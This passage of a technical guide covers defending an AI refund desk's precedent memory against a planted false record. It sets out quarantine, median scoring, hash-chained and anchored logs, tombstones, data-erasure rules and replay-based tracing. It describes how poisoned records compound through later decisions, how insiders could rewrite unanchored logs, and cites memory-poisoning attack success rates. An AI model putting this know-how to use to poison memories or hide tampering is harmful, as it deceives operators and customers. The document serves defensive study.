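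The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 sampled removals found that the content justified only 2, while 26 of the others removed a memory relevant to the question. The model had to judge each memory without seeing the question or the original conversation. Bhowmik retrieved ten memories per question, so losing one often made no difference. At a desk that retrieves only three records, losing a legitimate one would matter more and could make room for P.

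### Confirming an outcome before using it

The desk can't recognise a false precedent from its text, so it can hold each new record in quarantine before using it. Employees can inspect a quarantined record, but searches for similar cases do not return it. The record becomes available as a precedent once an employee has reviewed the decision or later evidence, such as a plumber's report on the boiler, has settled the question. This is close to the storage rule that worked best in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where agents kept only work that matched a known answer.

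Quarantine also slows the copying of errors. In the earlier illustration, each tainted record produced 1.2 more when the desk stored 80% of its decisions. If the desk confirms and releases only 20%, each tainted record produces 5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.3 more, for an expected total of about 1.4 records including the original. The total should be lower still if reviewers correct some of the tainted decisions.

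Waiting alone is not enough. In one of Louck's tests, attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time when up to eight other sessions passed between planting a memory and using it. If the desk released every record after thirty days without reviewing it, P would still influence decisions, starting a month later.

A single later event can also be misleading. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examined agents that write themselves lessons after one task and then choose between tools in a later one. After a failure caused by chance, agents chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in memory, and 11.6% of the time on average with a lesson written after the failure. With such a lesson, one model, Qwen 3.8 Max, chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time. A disputed payment or an angry complaint might be equally weak evidence of whether a refund decision was correct,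 so the desk should treat it as a reason to review the decision.

Human review is more reliable for clear-cut records than for close calls. In the study by Yao and colleagues, annotators reached the intended answer in all 70 clear-cut cases they judged, but the policy did not directly decide 35 of their 40 close calls. Even a confirmed outcome in a close case is still partly a matter of opinion, so the desk could mark such records as judgment calls and give them less weight.

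Customers have good reason to appeal a refusal but not an approval, so if the desk confirms only appealed decisions, its precedents may include too many successful appeals and too few ordinary refusals. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions would prevent this. Employees should also check some evidence independently, because a forged video that deceives the model may deceive them too.

Quarantine makes the desk learn more slowly, which is a particular disadvantage after a policy change, when the desk needs new precedents quickly. Quarantine also doesn't protect against someone who can mark a record as confirmed directly in the database. The desk can prevent this by accepting a confirmation only if it matches a review in a tamper-evident log, much as Rahman and Kim do for safety checks.

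### Limiting the weight of any one record

If a false record gets through anyway, the desk can still limit its effect by using the median of the retrieved scores in place of the mean. The median is the middle value when the scores are in order. For P and the two honest records, with scores of 95, 30 and 20, it is 30. The hot-water request then scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 55+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 30=42.5$$

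and the desk refuses it. The result would be the same if P had a score of 60 or 100.

Using the median works only if P is the one tainted record among the three. Suppose the desk had switched to the median after paying the first claim, when D1 was already in the store with a score of 51.7. The second request would retrieve scores of 95, 51.7 and 30. The median would be 51.7 and the new score 53.4, so the desk would pay.

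Even if the desk uses the median from the start, P can still influence later decisions through the records it helps to create:

| Request | Records retrieved | Median | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P (95), 30, 20 | 30 | 42.5 | Refused |
| Second | P (95), first decision (42.5), 30 | 42.5 | 48.8 | Refused |
| Third | P (95), first decision (42.5), second decision (48.8) | 48.8 | 51.9 | Paid |

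Quarantine would stop this. If the desk kept its first two decisions out of searches, all three requests would retrieve P and the same two honest records, and each would score 42.5.

An attacker who plants two records with scores of 95 can defeat the median. If the third record has a genuine score of 30, the median is 95 and the new score is 75. Using the mean would have given a new score of only 64.2, so the median makes the damage worse once false records are in the majority. The median can also suppress useful information, for example when one precedent reflects a new policy and the other two reflect the old one.

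Karunanidhi suggests a limit on untrusted places, which would address the case of two planted records. If the desk allows at most one unconfirmed record among the three, the median always lies between the scores of the two confirmed ones. A false record could move the result within that range but not beyond it. This depends on the confirmations being correct and on the desk having at least two confirmed cases that are similar enough. If the desk doesn't have two such cases, an employee should decide the claim.

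Since a real language model doesn't calculate a mean, the desk could instead have it score the request three times, each time with a different retrieved record, and use the median score. Under the example's formula, the scores would be 75, 42.5 and 37.5, so the median would again be 42.5. This takes three model calls instead of one. For yes-or-no verdicts, it amounts to a majority vote.

Whichever method the desk uses, it should count records from the same customer or from linked accounts as one. Louck found a similar weakness in the rule requiring two trusted sources. When an attacker controlled two sources that depended on the same provider, a simple count let 67% of attacks through, while a check that treated the two as one source stopped them all.

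## Keeping an append-only log of decisions

If P gets past these defences, the refund desk will have to work out which decisions it influenced and what they should have been. Both depend on what the desk recorded at the time. The standard tool is an append-only log, a history that software can add to but nobody can change or shorten unnoticed. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it, so an operator may have to build much of the recovery process themselves.

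### What an event should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight groups of fields for each action an agent takes: the proposed action, the rules that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent retrieved, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. A decision memory needs more detail about retrieval. The table shows a suitable log event for the first poisoned request at the refund desk, where H1, H2 and H3 are the honest records with scores of 30, 20 and 25.

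| Field | Content for the first poisoned request | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Event number, request number, time | Matching the decision to its payment |
| Case facts | The customer's text and attachments, exactly as the model received them | Scoring the request again |
| Retrieved records | Rank 1: H1, similarity 0.91, score 30. Rank 2: H2, 0.88, 20. Rank 3: P, 0.86, 95 | Finding every decision that had P in view |
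| Near misses | Rank 4: H3, 0.84, 25 | Seeing which record P pushed out |
| Versions | Policy, prompt, scoring model and settings, embedding model, index | Repeating the decision under the same conditions |
| Result | 51.7, paid, with the stated reason | Measuring the error |
| Source | Customer account, write channel, origin of each attachment | Finding other records from the same person |
| Reviewer | Nobody (otherwise the name, time, verdict and what the reviewer had seen) | Separating independent judgments from approvals of the desk's own verdict |

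For each retrieved record, the log should list the score the model received, which can differ from the score in the record if the index held an outdated copy.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent memory that stores a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from it, with every entry. An investigator can use the hash to confirm a reconstructed prompt but can't recover a lost prompt from it, so the hash can't replace the prompt's text.

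Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's private reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid logging it. The refund desk should still log the stated reason, because it becomes part of the new record and later models will read it.

Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check involved. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right event. They wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with a very basic log, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But an operator looking for every decision that retrieved P would have a similar problem if the identifiers appeared only in free text.

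The reviewer field should record more than a name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and software versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If an employee at the refund desk approved D1, its event should therefore also show whether they had already read P.

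### Logging reads as well as writes

A log that recorded only writes would show that P entered the store and that D1, D2 and D3 followed with rising scores. It wouldn't show that the desk had retrieved P for all three, so an honest approval from the same week would look just like them.

Repeating the searches later won't show what they originally returned, because the store has changed. If an investigator repeated the first request's search after the third decision, it would return D1 itself and probably D2 and D3, but not P. A new embedding model could also change the ranking, and an approximate search may return different records after someone rebuilds the index.

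The desk should also log reads for refused requests, since a refusal with a raised score becomes a precedent too. It should log reads by the nightly summary job and any other agent that searches the store. Otherwise P could influence the guidance without the log showing the link.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a common format for agent memory operations, with software that logs every search as well as every write. The stated purpose of logging searches is to detect someone extracting private data, and a count of searches may be enough for that. Tracing a poisoned record also requires logging what each search returned.

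### A hash chain of four rows

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

In a hash chain, each row's hash covers both the row and the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses

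$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

where e_i is event number i, written in a standard format, and ∥ means joining the two pieces of data. The standard format matters because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash.

A toy version is easy to check by hand. It represents each event by a number, which is the event's score times ten. The starting hash is 0, and each new hash is the last three digits of (7 × previous hash + event's number).

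| Row | Event | Number | Original hash | Hash if row 2 said 40.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P enters the store with a score of 95 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | First request, 51.7 | 517 | 167 | 050 |
| 3 | Second request, 56.9 | 569 | 738 | 919 |
| 4 | Third request, 61.4 | 614 | 780 | 047 |

Suppose an employee changes the score in row 2 from 51.7 to 40.0 to make the memory look unaffected. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 050 for row 2, but the stored hash is 167. If the employee replaces 167 with 050, the hash stored in row 3 is wrong, because it should now be 919 instead of 738. The employee would have to recalculate the hash in every later row, and the final hash would change from 780 to 047.

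After that, nothing inside the database reveals the edit. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can run it. (It does prevent someone from finding a different row with the same hash, a simpler trick that works on the toy version.) Only someone who had kept the original 780 elsewhere could tell that the history had changed.

The end of the chain has the same weakness. If the employee deletes row 4, the first three rows still verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a plain chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both the edit and the deletion of the last event. The simulated attacker evidently did not change the later hashes, since a plain chain would otherwise have detected nothing.

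Events can also disappear from the end of the log by accident. In one experiment, Shaw set a database to confirm each write before it had reached the disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified because only events at the end were missing.

### Proving one event with a Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain means recalculating all of it. A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one event with far less data. The software hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. For four events with hashes ℓ₁ to ℓ₄, the root is

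$$R_4=H\big(H(\ell_1\|\ell_2)\,\|\,H(\ell_3\|\ell_4)\big)$$

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third event belongs to this tree, the desk gives the auditor the event, ℓ₄ and H(ℓ₁∥ℓ₂). The auditor calculates ℓ₃ from the event, combines it with ℓ₄, combines the result with H(ℓ₁∥ℓ₂), and checks that the answer equals the root. The other three events stay private.

This proof needed two hashes for four events, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a million events,

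$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)\approx 19.9$$

so the proof takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. A customer who disputes a refusal could therefore verify the logged decision without seeing anybody else's claim.

A different proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the desk has only added events since the auditor's last visit. Suppose the auditor kept R₄ and the log now has six events. In the design behind Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, the new root is

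$$R_6=H\big(R_4\,\|\,H(\ell_5\|\ell_6)\big)$$

The desk sends H(ℓ₅∥ℓ₆), and the auditor combines it with the old R₄ and compares the result with the new root. If someone had altered or removed one of the first four events, the desk couldn't produce a value that makes the result match the new root. When the old number of events isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes but is still about as short as the proof for a single event.

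### Keeping a copy of the hash elsewhere

All these checks rely on a hash that the person rewriting the log can't alter. Storing one outside the system is called anchoring. The desk could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, save it in storage that prevents overwriting, or record it with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. They estimate that anchoring the log once every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A refund desk that mainly wants to investigate its own mistakes probably doesn't need a blockchain.

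Anchoring also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the Merkle tree detected this in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues. Adding anchoring exposed it at all ten positions they tried.

The interval between anchors matters because events logged since the last anchor are not yet protected. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred events at a time were waiting for a signed checkpoint. An insider who planted a record and removed its event before the next checkpoint could leave no trace in the log.

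The first version of memorywire has no such protection. Its audit log is append-only "by code convention", meaning the program has commands to add rows but none to change or delete them. But the log is part of an ordinary database file, so anyone who can write to the file can delete rows directly. Munirathinam acknowledges this and plans to add linked hashes, exports to write-once storage and a restricted database account.

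| Event | Code convention | Hash chain | Hash chain with an outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old row directly | Undetected | Detected, unless they recalculate the later hashes | Detected |
| Someone deletes the newest rows | Undetected | Undetected | Detected if an anchor covers those rows |
| Someone rewrites the whole history | Undetected | Undetected | Detected for the anchored part |
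| A customer submits a false claim through the normal form | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

A hash chain only reveals a change after it has happened. It is useful to combine it with a database account that can add rows but not alter them, which prevents some changes. The desk also has to verify the chain regularly, because a break goes unnoticed until someone checks.

### Cancelling a record without deleting its history

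Suppose an employee discovers that P is false. Deleting row 1 from the log would break the chain and destroy the evidence. MemLineage instead adds a tombstone, a new event that identifies the cancelled entry and gives the reason. The original entry stays in the log, and the proofs that it belongs there still work. At the refund desk, row 5 might record that P was cancelled because its evidence was forged. The software would then leave P out of searches, but investigators could still read it in full.

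In MemLineage, every writer also signs its entries with a private key. Before an entry reaches the model, the software checks its signature and that it is in the log. If an intruder had used a stolen database password to insert P directly, P would fail these checks, provided the signing keys were stored elsewhere.

If P arrived through the normal claim form, the desk's own software would sign it and P would pass both checks. Ouyang and Hou tested a version of their system that had only signatures and log proofs. It stopped an attack that planted entries under an unregistered writer, but failed against two in which the agent wrote the poisoned entry. The test used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so it shows which route each check covers, but not how often an attack would succeed.

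A tombstone for P leaves D1, D2 and D3 in use. MemLineage links each entry to the entries that were in view when it was written, which helps an investigator find D1, D2 and D3.

An attacker could also misuse tombstones by cancelling the desk's strict precedents, which would raise later scores without adding any false records. The desk should therefore require a second person to approve each tombstone. An improper tombstone is at least visible in the log, and a later event can reverse it.

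### Recording a decision before acting on it

If the desk pays before it logs, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record. Shaw studied Oathpost, a service that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Oathpost replies only after the event is safely in the database. If it can't store the event, it returns an error, and a client set to strict mode then refuses the action.

Shaw ran 70 tests covering normal operation and 13 kinds of fault, such as database crashes, network failures and a full disk. All 125,112 decisions that clients received were in the log exactly once.

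At low load, storing the event took about 45% of the server's time per decision. In five repetitions on a single laptop, one organisation's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second (range 19.4 to 63.9) while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Each new row needs the previous row's hash, so events for the same chain must be stored one at a time. Separate chains can run in parallel, and four organisations together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

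This would hardly affect a refund desk, which could handle about five million claims a day at 58.5 decisions per second. Writes take 13 milliseconds on average, while a language model may need seconds to score a claim. The bigger problem is that the desk stops deciding whenever its log is unavailable. Under most of the faults Shaw tested, the service refused between a fifth and a quarter of all requests, mainly those that arrived during the 20-second fault in each 75-second run. Refunds can wait for a database to restart, but a system that screens card payments at the till may not be able to wait.

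The faults also produced records of decisions that had no effect. In 287 cases the log contained a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor can't assume that a logged approval led to a payment, so the desk should log the payment as a separate event with the same request number.

Shaw concluded from the code that a client retrying after a rare type of failure could record the same decision twice, though this never happened in the tests. In a decision memory, D1 and its duplicate could take up two of the three retrieved places. The desk can avoid this by allowing only one precedent per request number, however many events the log contains for that request.

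### Faithful copies of false records

An anchored log can prove that an event existed in a particular form before a particular time. The proof depends on the anchor because the event's timestamp comes from the desk's clock. Neither the hash nor the signature shows whether the shower ran cold, and the log preserves P's invented claim as faithfully as an honest one. Munirathinam makes the same point about memorywire, which accurately stores whatever a deceived agent gives it.

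The log can also miss events. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise that every action reaches their recorder, and a program that bypasses it leaves no entries to verify. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false when they are written, so the log can protect only the history from before the break-in.

An exact copy of a false record is still useful evidence. P's wording, attachments and customer account may lead an investigator to other planted records, and deleting P would have destroyed that evidence.

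### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A refund event may contain a customer's name, address and photographs. Keeping this data may violate the customer's right to have it erased, but if the desk deletes it from row 2, nobody can recalculate the row's hash, and the chain looks as if someone had tampered with it.

The solution is to put a hash of the text in the chain and store the text itself separately. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises AI agents' actions and logs its decisions this way. The gateway encrypts sensitive content and stores it in columns that the row's hash doesn't directly cover. To erase old content, it clears those columns, leaves the row in place and adds an event recording the erasure. The chain can still be verified because the hashes it depends on haven't changed.

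Another method is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key. This also makes the encrypted copies in old backups unreadable, so the operator doesn't have to find and edit them. It works only if nobody can recover the key. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key achieves nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, but by their formula the software can calculate that key again from a master secret. Destroying a batch key for good would also make other customers' events in the batch unreadable. A separate random key for each customer avoids both problems.

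The remaining hash can still reveal the erased text if it was short or predictable, because someone could guess the text, hash the guess and compare the results. To prevent this, the desk can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and erase the number when it erases the text. The request number and the score may still relate to an identifiable person. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining data and how long the operator keeps it.

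The choice of what to erase also affects later repairs. If the identifiers of the retrieved records remain, the desk can still see that P was retrieved for D1. But it can't score D1 again without the facts of the case. When the desk erases facts from the log, it must also erase them from the decision record, its embedding and any summary that contains them.

### Legal duties

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose or has processed it unlawfully. Article 17 has no general exception for append-only logs. It does exempt data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, so a fraudster who planted P couldn't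 necessarily use it to make the desk destroy the evidence.

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market or in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the reference database and the input data that produced a match. This is close to logging retrieval. The article does not require hash chains or other cryptography.

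According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased results feed into later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. D1's influence on D2 fits this description well. The wording doesn't settle whether a system "continues to learn" if its memory grows while the model's weights stay the same, but an operator would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

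These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act originally set a general date of 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Annex III includes the assessment of people's creditworthiness, so it could cover a system that sets credit limits. It doesn't mention refunds for holiday rentals, so the refund desk would probably not be covered.

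As Shaw notes, the AI Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep these logs for at least six months. That may be too short for repairing a decision memory, because P could sit unused for longer than that before a similar claim arrives. The desk should keep the relevant events as long as P or any of its descendants could still influence a score, subject to the limits on personal data.

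## Finding the entry behind a wrong decision

The refund desk can use the log to find every decision made with P in context, but only once somebody suspects P. Before that, the desk sees at most a few odd payments, each with a plausible reason.

### Warning signs

The first sign is drift in the scores for one kind of case. The three poisoned hot-water claims scored 51.7, 56.9 and 61.4, while the older legitimate records have scores between 20 and 30. If 5 of 1,000 claims in a month concern hot water and each scores 15 points too high, the desk's overall average rises by only 0.075, so the desk has to track each kind of case separately. A new policy or a cold month with more broken boilers can also cause drift.

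Test requests with settled answers give clearer evidence. The desk can score them every night without saving the verdicts. If an answer changes while the model, prompt and policy stay the same, the memory is the likely cause. For example, the hot-water request's score would rise from 40 to 51.7 the night after P arrived. But these tests cover only the kinds of claim that somebody thought to include.

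The desk can also compare scores with and without the memory. Without it, the hot-water request scores 55, based only on the model's reading of the policy. When the store held only honest records, the memory lowered that score by 15 points. With P in the store, the memory lowers it by only 3.3 points, and by the third poisoned request it raises it by 6.4. The desk needs to know the earlier gap so that it can detect a change, because judged by the size of the gap alone, the first poisoned decision would look less suspicious than the clean one.

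### Why operators blame the model

An operator who notices the payments will probably look at the model first. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose reporting agents start putting customer identifiers into board reports. The company retrains the model and the violation stops, but it returns one reporting cycle later. The cause is a false compliance policy that someone uploaded to the agents' shared memory months earlier, and retraining does not remove it.

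To test whether existing tools would find the cause, they planted documents of this kind in a three-agent system and collected 64 confirmed failures. They applied three published methods that use an agent's log to find the source of its failure. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the memory and 32 to the model, and the third returned "ambiguous" every time.

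Of the three methods tested, the paper's abstract mentions only the one that was always wrong. All 64 failures came from memory, so a method that always answered "memory" would have got a perfect score, and the test doesn't measure how well any method separates the two causes. The methods were also built to answer a different question: which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about relying on such tools after a suspected memory attack. Ahad and colleagues also cite 31 organisations as real examples of the retraining loop, but these appear to be the 31 companies in Microsoft's review, which were planting memories themselves.

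The same paper contains a proof that a poisoned system and a misaligned model with a clean memory can produce logs that look identical to anyone who examines only the model. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) gives a more general limit for an investigator who only observes. Suppose two possible causes are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence they produce differs by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). The investigator then picks the wrong cause with a probability of at least

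$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.2, that is 40%. Reading the same log more carefully doesn't help, but changing something and running the decision again can.

The system's explanation may also mislead. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, an agent can explain its action fluently without naming the memory behind it, and operators may then retrain a model when they should quarantine a record. D1's stated reason would probably discuss the broken shower and not mention P. The model's reasoning, if the desk can see it, is sometimes more useful. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document in 59 of 65 cases. In the other six, the model followed the document without citing it.

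### Withholding one record at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, divide an investigation into four stages: find a starting point, trace backward to the source, trace forward to the consequences, and judge what happened. At the refund desk, the starting point is a payment that an employee has reviewed and found to be wrong. The backward trace then goes like this:

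1. Recover from the log the records that the model received, their scores, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model.
2. Run the decision again with nothing changed, to check that the replay gives the original result.
3. Withhold one record and search again, so that the next most similar record takes its place.
4. Score the request again and note the change.
5. Put the record back and repeat the test for each of the others.

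For the first poisoned request, where H3 was the next record in line, the results are:

| Record withheld | Records in view | Score | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P (95), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 51.7 | | Paid |
| P | H1 (30), H2 (20), H3 (25) | 40.0 | −11.7 | Refused |
| H1 | P (95), H2 (20), H3 (25) | 50.8 | −0.8 | Paid |
| H2 | P (95), H1 (30), H3 (25) | 52.5 | +0.8 | Paid |

P stands out. The second search matters because withholding a record without replacing it gives the remaining records more weight. Without a replacement, withholding H1 would raise the score by 4.6 and withholding H2 by 7.1, so both honest records would look much more influential than they are.

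The search has to use the store as it was at the time of the decision. The near misses in the log make this easy when only one record is withheld. Withholding two or three records requires two or three logged near misses, or a reconstruction of the old store.

Investigators often skip the second step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reviews earlier studies that changed an agent's history and ran it again, and finds that none reported measuring replay accuracy, though their conclusions required it. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), deciding which reconstructed situations are faithful enough to analyse comes before any search for causes. Randomness or hidden state can change a result even when the investigator has changed nothing.

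The desk's formula always gives the same score, but a language model may not. Suppose a model approves a request 90% of the time with P in its input and 50% of the time without it. If the desk runs each version three times and takes the majority verdict, the version without P will still approve the request half the time, and in those cases the desk will miss P. With 20 runs of each version, the expected difference of 40 percentage points is about three times its standard error.

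*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests memories with repeated pairs of runs that start from the same saved state with the same random seed. Instead of deleting a memory, a language model rewrites it to remove the suspected harmful part and keep the rest. Changing only the recorded outcome, as in the audit described earlier, follows the same idea. One example shows why a memory's text is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. An airline-booking agent retrieves a harmless memory that looks suspicious on several automatic measures, and an ordinary-looking one that contains the attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the second prevents the theft. Testing every retrieved memory this way takes too long for live use, so the researchers train a separate model on the replay results to estimate each memory's risk before the agent acts.

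Ahad and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure. They removed documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and ran the system three times after each removal. They treated the first document whose removal ended the violation as the cause. The procedure found the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, the model kept writing patient identifiers after the document was removed because of the clinical vocabulary that had built up around it. These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the criteria the researchers had set. Between versions, they had increased the number of repetitions and replaced a test document, so the figures may somewhat overstate the procedure's accuracy.

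### When records support each other

By the third poisoned request, withholding single records no longer changes the decision.

| Records withheld | Records in view | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P (95), D1 (51.7), D2 (56.9) | 61.4 | Paid |
| P | D1 (51.7), D2 (56.9), H1 (30) | 50.6 | Paid |
| D1 | P (95), D2 (56.9), H1 (30) | 57.8 | Paid |
| D2 | P (95), D1 (51.7), H1 (30) | 56.9 | Paid |
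| P and D1 | D2 (56.9), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 45.3 | Refused |
| P and D2 | D1 (51.7), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 44.4 | Refused |
| D1 and D2 | P (95), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 51.7 | Paid |
| All three | H1 (30), H2 (20), H3 (25) | 40.0 | Refused |

Withholding P lowers the score by 10.8, but D1 and D2 keep it above 50, so the verdict doesn't change. An investigator who looked only at the verdicts in the first four rows might therefore conclude that no record was responsible. The 10.8 drop also understates P's effect, because P raised the scores of D1 and D2. If P had never existed, this request would have scored 46.3, about 15 points less than it did.

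*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of several agents, describes the same problem. When several causes are each sufficient, removing any one has almost no effect, so an investigator must also remove them together. The number of possible groups grows quickly. For k retrieved records, it is

$$2^k-1$$

That is 7 for the desk's three records but 65,535 for the sixteen that CaseLaw retrieves, before any repeated runs.

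Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, propose a cheaper way to deal with groups. Their filter for document searches withholds each of k retrieved documents in turn, which takes k + 1 model calls per question. It removes the document whose absence most changes the answer or makes the model less uncertain. They state plainly that the filter is blind when two or more documents support the same falsehood. As a remedy, they suggest removing the most influential document and then testing the rest again. Removing up to m documents takes at most

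$$1+\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}(k-j)$$

calls, or six for two of the desk's three records. They have written the code for this but report no results.

The method would work at the refund desk because scores show partial effects. In the first round, withholding P has the largest effect. In the second, withholding D2 as well lowers the score to 44.4. If the desk's model gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and always the same verdict for the same input, the first round would show no effect for any record, so the records couldn't be ranked.

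Grouping records by lineage is a better shortcut. The log shows that D1 had P in view and D2 had both P and D1, so these three form an obvious group. Withholding all three takes one extra run and gives a score of 40. Records from the same customer account or the same import are also worth testing together. The desk must still fill the empty places with honest records, because with no records at all the request would score 55 and the desk would pay, which could lead an investigator to blame the model again.

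Gao and colleagues, whose benchmark *MemPoison* has 1,227 test cases, measured how often removing planted records undoes the damage. Removal turned the poisoned response into a clean one in 95.7% of cases with a single false record, 88.9% with a claim split across several harmless-looking records, and 92.2% with records that take effect only in a particular situation. The researchers already knew which records they had planted, so these figures show how well removal works once the right records have been found and don't measure how hard it is to find them.

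To see how two records work together, Gao and colleagues compare their separate effects with their joint effect:

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

where Δ is the change in the response after removing one record or both. For a split claim that needs both pieces, removing either piece or both prevents the harm. Counting prevented harm as 1, Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. P and D1 behave in the opposite way in the third request. Removing either alone doesn't stop the payment but removing both does, so Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A positive value points to pieces that depend on each other, and a negative one to copies that can replace each other. Testing single records will often find the first kind but can completely miss the second.

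The situational records had much less effect in ordinary contexts, so an investigator should replay the exact request that went wrong rather than a simplified one. They were also the hardest to block as they were written to memory. A consistency check on new records cut the corruption rate from 45.4% to 4.8% for single false records, but only from 76.7% to 27.8% for situational ones.

### MemAudit: influence and contradiction together

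Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a search for records that disagree with their neighbours. The audit begins with a set of harmful events that someone has already noticed. For each event, the software withholds every retrieved memory in turn and calculates an influence score:

$$I(m)=h(\text{original output})-h(\text{output without }m)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The software adds up each memory's scores over all the events. If the desk scored its three poisoned payments this way, using the store as it was at each decision, P would score 1 on each of the first two and 0 on the third, for a total of 2. Every other record would total 0. Scoring several events therefore helps to find a record that scores 0 on one of them. But if the desk had already deleted P and audited only the fourth payment, every record would score 0, because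 whichever of D1, D2 and D3 was removed, the other two would take its place.

The second score comes from a graph of the whole memory that links similar records. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares the linked records, and each record m gets an anomaly score from its neighbours n:

$$A(m)=\sum_{n}w(m,n)\,\text{sim}(m,n)$$

where w measures contradiction and sim measures similarity. A record that contradicts many close neighbours gets a high score. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

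$$S(m)=\alpha\,\tilde I(m)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde A(m)$$

The default α of 0.6 gives influence slightly more weight. The software removes the highest-ranked memories only after analysing every event, so an early removal can't affect later results.

Tan and colleagues tested this on memories poisoned with MINJA, an attack carried out through ordinary user queries. The two tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, with 20% of the memory poisoned, and shopping on a simulated website, with 15% poisoned. The table shows attack success rates.

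| Task and model | Before the audit | After: influence only | After: contradiction only | After: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
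| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

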